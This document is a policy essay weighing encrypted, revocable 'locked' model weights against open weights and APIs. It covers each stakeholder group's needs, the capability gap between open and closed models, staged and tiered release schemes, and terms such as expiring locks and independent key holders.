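
Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that the licence terms for the first three generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models allowed Google to restrict their use remotely. Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache licence, which has no such clause. The downloaded files had no lock, so the clause was mainly a legal risk for businesses that built on Gemma. Its removal suggests that Google valued wider adoption more than the clause, though Google may have had other reasons.

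Advocates also have commercial interests. CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) says Hugging Face is being acquired by Nvidia, which publishes open models, offers a design for running locked ones, and sells the chips for both. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the debate about open models. Each group's needs may therefore be a better guide to whether it would accept locked weights than its leaders' statements.

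### What each group needs

The answers in this table are inferences from those needs.

| Group | What it needs most | Would it take a lock instead of equally good open weights? | Would it take a lock instead of an API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free software advocates | Control of their own copies | No | No, since both deny users control |
| Academic researchers | To inspect, change and keep a model | No | Yes, with research tools and a fixed version |
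| Companies with private data | Privacy and reliable operation | Only for better service or a lower price | Probably |
| Governments | Continuity | No | Yes, if nobody abroad can stop it quickly |
| Safety researchers who favour limited openness | Outside scrutiny without irreversible spread | Yes, for dangerous models | Only if it allows deeper scrutiny |

Free software advocates object to needing permission at all, so better terms would do little to persuade them. Academic researchers have a more practical objection. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that the extra information companies provide about closed models does not generally solve the problems those models cause for science. Documentation and attestation certificates for a locked model are also extra information, although a certificate is harder to fake. But many researchers want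 to study the most capable models, which they can now reach only through an API. A locked copy that stayed the same and let them see its internal activity would be a real improvement.

Companies are the most likely to accept locked weights. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed about 1,400 developers on what made open models difficult to use. Infrastructure costs came first, at 27%, followed by security, privacy or compliance at 26%, maintenance at 24%, and deployment complexity at 23%. Only 18% mentioned difficulty with fine-tuning. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools rather than weak models. A supplier of locked machines could take over much of the maintenance and compliance work, but so could a supplier of open models, whose customers could later change suppliers without changing models.

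A government that buys AI from abroad does not want anyone to be able to switch that AI off, but it may want a switch for models that its own companies export. The same government could easily propose something like the US shutdown bill in one year and make complaints like Europe's about the June order in another.

Safety researchers who favour limited openness are the only group that would see the lock itself as a benefit. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, recommend full release only for models whose risks would be broadly acceptable even with the safeguards removed. For riskier models they suggest staged release, access for vetted researchers, or downloads for approved users, which they think would keep many of the benefits of openness. This shows that at least one open-weight developer accepts some restrictions.

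### How good the alternatives are

A locked model gives its recipient almost nothing that an equally capable open model doesn't. The recipient can run either on its own premises, and can also run an open model inside protected hardware to prove which software is running. A locked model becomes attractive only when it is more capable than the best available open model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days, using an index that combines several tests. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

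A hospital that can use Kimi would therefore gain about three months of progress by choosing a locked copy of the best closed model, if its developer offered one. A defence contractor that cannot use Chinese models would gain about six months. But if the developer released the locked version two months after launching the model through its API, the hospital would have only about a month before an open model caught up, and installing the machine could take most of that time.

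How much such a gap matters depends on the work and the price. Suppose an open model passed 65% of a company's coding tasks and a closed one passed 85%, but the open model cost a tenth as much. The open model would fail more than twice as often. If its attempts were independent, two attempts would raise its success rate to about 88% and still cost only a fifth as much as one attempt by the closed model. In practice, a model that fails a task once will often fail it again, so the second attempt would help less.

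The gap also varies by subject. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model for cybersecurity performed about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Mozilla's figures from September show almost no gap on some coding tests, but a large one on very long documents. In a test with several facts hidden in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. A hospital that wants to search decades of patient records might have a good reason to buy a locked Gemini, while a company that builds websites probably would not.

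A locked copy can have large advantages over an API to the same strong model. For example, a hospital that is not allowed to send its records to anyone else cannot process them through an API. Without a locked copy, it would have to use a weaker open model or no model at all.

### Restricted release as a stage or a tier

In most proposals, partial openness is either a stage that ends when the developer publishes the weights or a tier where a model may stay indefinitely. Casper and colleagues propose stages in which developers gradually widen access, watch for unexpected uses, and improve the safeguards before an irreversible release.

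A private lock serves this purpose poorly. In a footnote about fine-tuning services, Casper and colleagues observe that a developer using such a service as a trial would not want to block harmful training data, because the developer wants to see how people would really misuse the model. An air-gapped copy in a hospital would not show the developer this. To be a useful trial, a locked copy would have to report how people used it, and the customers who most want local copies would be the least willing to allow that.

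Z.AI has tried staged release. According to Tse and colleagues, it cited the risk of misuse when it first gave its GLM-5.3 model only to vetted security partners, who tested it in controlled settings. It then offered wider access and an API, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. GLM-5.3 topped Barry's comparison of open models on cybersecurity, so the danger was real, but Z.AI still completed the release. The licence keeps some conditions, including, Lambert notes, a security review above a $10 billion threshold.

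Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a model becomes more open as evidence of its safety improves. For models that are too dangerous for general release but useful to science, they suggest allowing only researchers with verified credentials to download the weights, an idea they take from medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox without receiving the weights. They also mention Deep-Lock, an early method of encrypting a model's weights so that only people with a key can modify the model.

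*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* puts models for learning in an open tier, models for research and development in a middle tier with controls that increase with capability, and the most capable models in a top tier that the public cannot download. Each model goes into the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its intended use and safety record. A model with modest capabilities could therefore be placed in the top tier if it can run for long periods without supervision.

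Whether a model could ever leave the top tier depends on how the regulator defines it. If the tier means "close to the current frontier", today's best model would drop out within a few years as newer ones overtook it. If it means "able to help someone make a biological weapon", the model would stay there unless society became much better at preventing such attacks. The paper proposes criteria of both kinds but recommends that tests for dangerous capabilities dominate the decision.

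### Terms that would give something back

#### A lock that expires into full release

A developer could publish the encrypted weights on the first day and give the key to an independent custodian to publish on a set date. The release would then go ahead even if the developer went bankrupt or changed its mind. Recipients could use the fingerprint in a manifest to check that the unlocked file was the model they had been running.

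Everyone would eventually get all five abilities that open weights provide. But after the publication date nobody could recall the model, and criminals could get it just by waiting. The custodian could be allowed to postpone publication if new tests found a serious danger, though this would make the date less certain and give the developer a chance to lobby for a delay.

The length of the delay determines who benefits. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. If that closed model had been locked for a year, its weights would have become public about ten months after an open model had caught up. By then the release would add little to what most people could do, whether helpful or harmful, although scientists would still value the exact version that earlier papers had studied. A lock of two or three months would help start-ups much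 more. In cybersecurity, where open models are further behind, the same short lock would end well before an open model caught up, so the release would add more risk.

A developer could instead promise to publish its weights once an equally capable open model existed. This seems sensible, since the release would then add little risk. Tse and colleagues similarly judge a release by how much it adds to what people can already get. But if every developer made the same promise, each would be waiting for another to go first. Setting a latest release date would solve this problem.

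#### Keys held by an independent body

An independent key holder would protect recipients from the developer's commercial decisions, such as a sudden rise in the renewal price. The MAIAM paper proposes that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign models to tiers. The same bodies could also hold the keys or supervise the key holder.

Having an independent body hold the keys would slow the response to danger. A developer is often the first to learn that someone has bypassed its safeguards, but it would have to convince the key holder to act. A body that held the keys to many companies' models would also be an attractive target for thieves and governments. It would need funding too, and could become less independent if the developers paid.

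#### Revocation on published grounds, with an appeal

If the key holder published its grounds for revoking a model, a start-up could judge how likely it was to lose the model before building a business on it. The grounds could be based on the "red lines" that Tse and colleagues use to decide on releases, which cover serious cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A key holder bound by such a list could not revoke a model over criticism in a newspaper or a customer's refusal to pay more.

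It also could not act on a danger nobody had thought to list, and it might be unable to use secret evidence if the recipient had a right to see the case. A dangerous model may do harm if it keeps running during an appeal, but if the model stops, a hospital that wins its appeal will already have gone without it for weeks.

Separate rules for suspending one customer and for recalling a model from everyone would help. When the key holder suspects one customer of misuse, it could suspend that customer immediately and hear the appeal quickly, since nobody else would lose access. In a general recall, almost all of the recipients have done nothing wrong, so the key holder should have to present its evidence first unless the danger is immediate.

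#### Guaranteed access for researchers

This term would let accepted researchers inspect and change the model. Both of MAIAM's upper tiers would require access for auditors and people who test models by attacking them. Guaranteed access is more useful than the voluntary programmes some developers run, because the developer could not refuse its critics.

The main drawback of giving researchers readable weights would be the risk of a leak. Suppose each approved researcher had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 researchers, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 5%, and with 500 it would be about 39%. A single leak would make the model permanently available to everyone. Sandboxes reduce this risk, but they also limit the experiments researchers can do.

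Of the four terms, only expiry would give the weights to people nobody had approved. The other three would make a lock fairer, and could well be enough for many companies and some governments. They would not satisfy Mozilla's or the Open Source Initiative's principles, because users would still need permission. Even an expiring lock would probably divide advocates. A free software advocate would probably call the model unfree until the lock expired, while a scientist might think a six-month wait reasonable for a model that would otherwise have stayed behind an API forever.

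### When a temporary lock becomes permanent

Advocates have good reason to fear that locks will replace open release instead of leading to it. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will eventually become too capable for any level of openness to be safe, leaving most of the world without access to them. They consider this a natural consequence of careful risk management and possibly the safest course. On that view, a developer could start with a temporary lock, find new dangers at each review, and never publish the weights, without ever acting in bad faith.

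Income from licences could also make a developer reluctant to remove a lock it had adopted for safety. Lambert lists several recent open models whose licences require large companies to make a separate agreement with the developer. For Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open, the threshold is $20 million for companies that sell access to the model. Lambert notes that the courts have not tested many of these terms. A lock would let developers collect payment from these companies without going to court.

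There is little sign of this so far. In 2026 Google dropped its power to restrict Gemma, Z.AI completed its staged release, Amazon published Ergo, and, according to Mozilla, a major American laboratory returned to open weights. Mozilla also found that in August eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. But Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, and *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face. A change of policy by a few companies, or by the Chinese government, could therefore remove many of the alternatives that now keep locked models from mattering much.

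Buyers could also weaken those alternatives without intending to. A hospital that chooses a locked model because the model is three months ahead of the open ones may be choosing well for its patients. But if most hospitals do this, developers will have less reason to publish their weights, and the next hospital may have no open model to compare with the locked one. An advocate could therefore advise one hospital to buy a locked copy and still oppose locks as a general policy.

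Advocates are best protected when the developer settles how the lock will end before it begins. Outsiders can check the commitment if the developer has given the key to someone else, with a set publication date and narrow grounds for delay. If the developer says only that it will open the model "when it is safe", it has kept the decision for itself, and advocates would be sensible to treat the model as closed.
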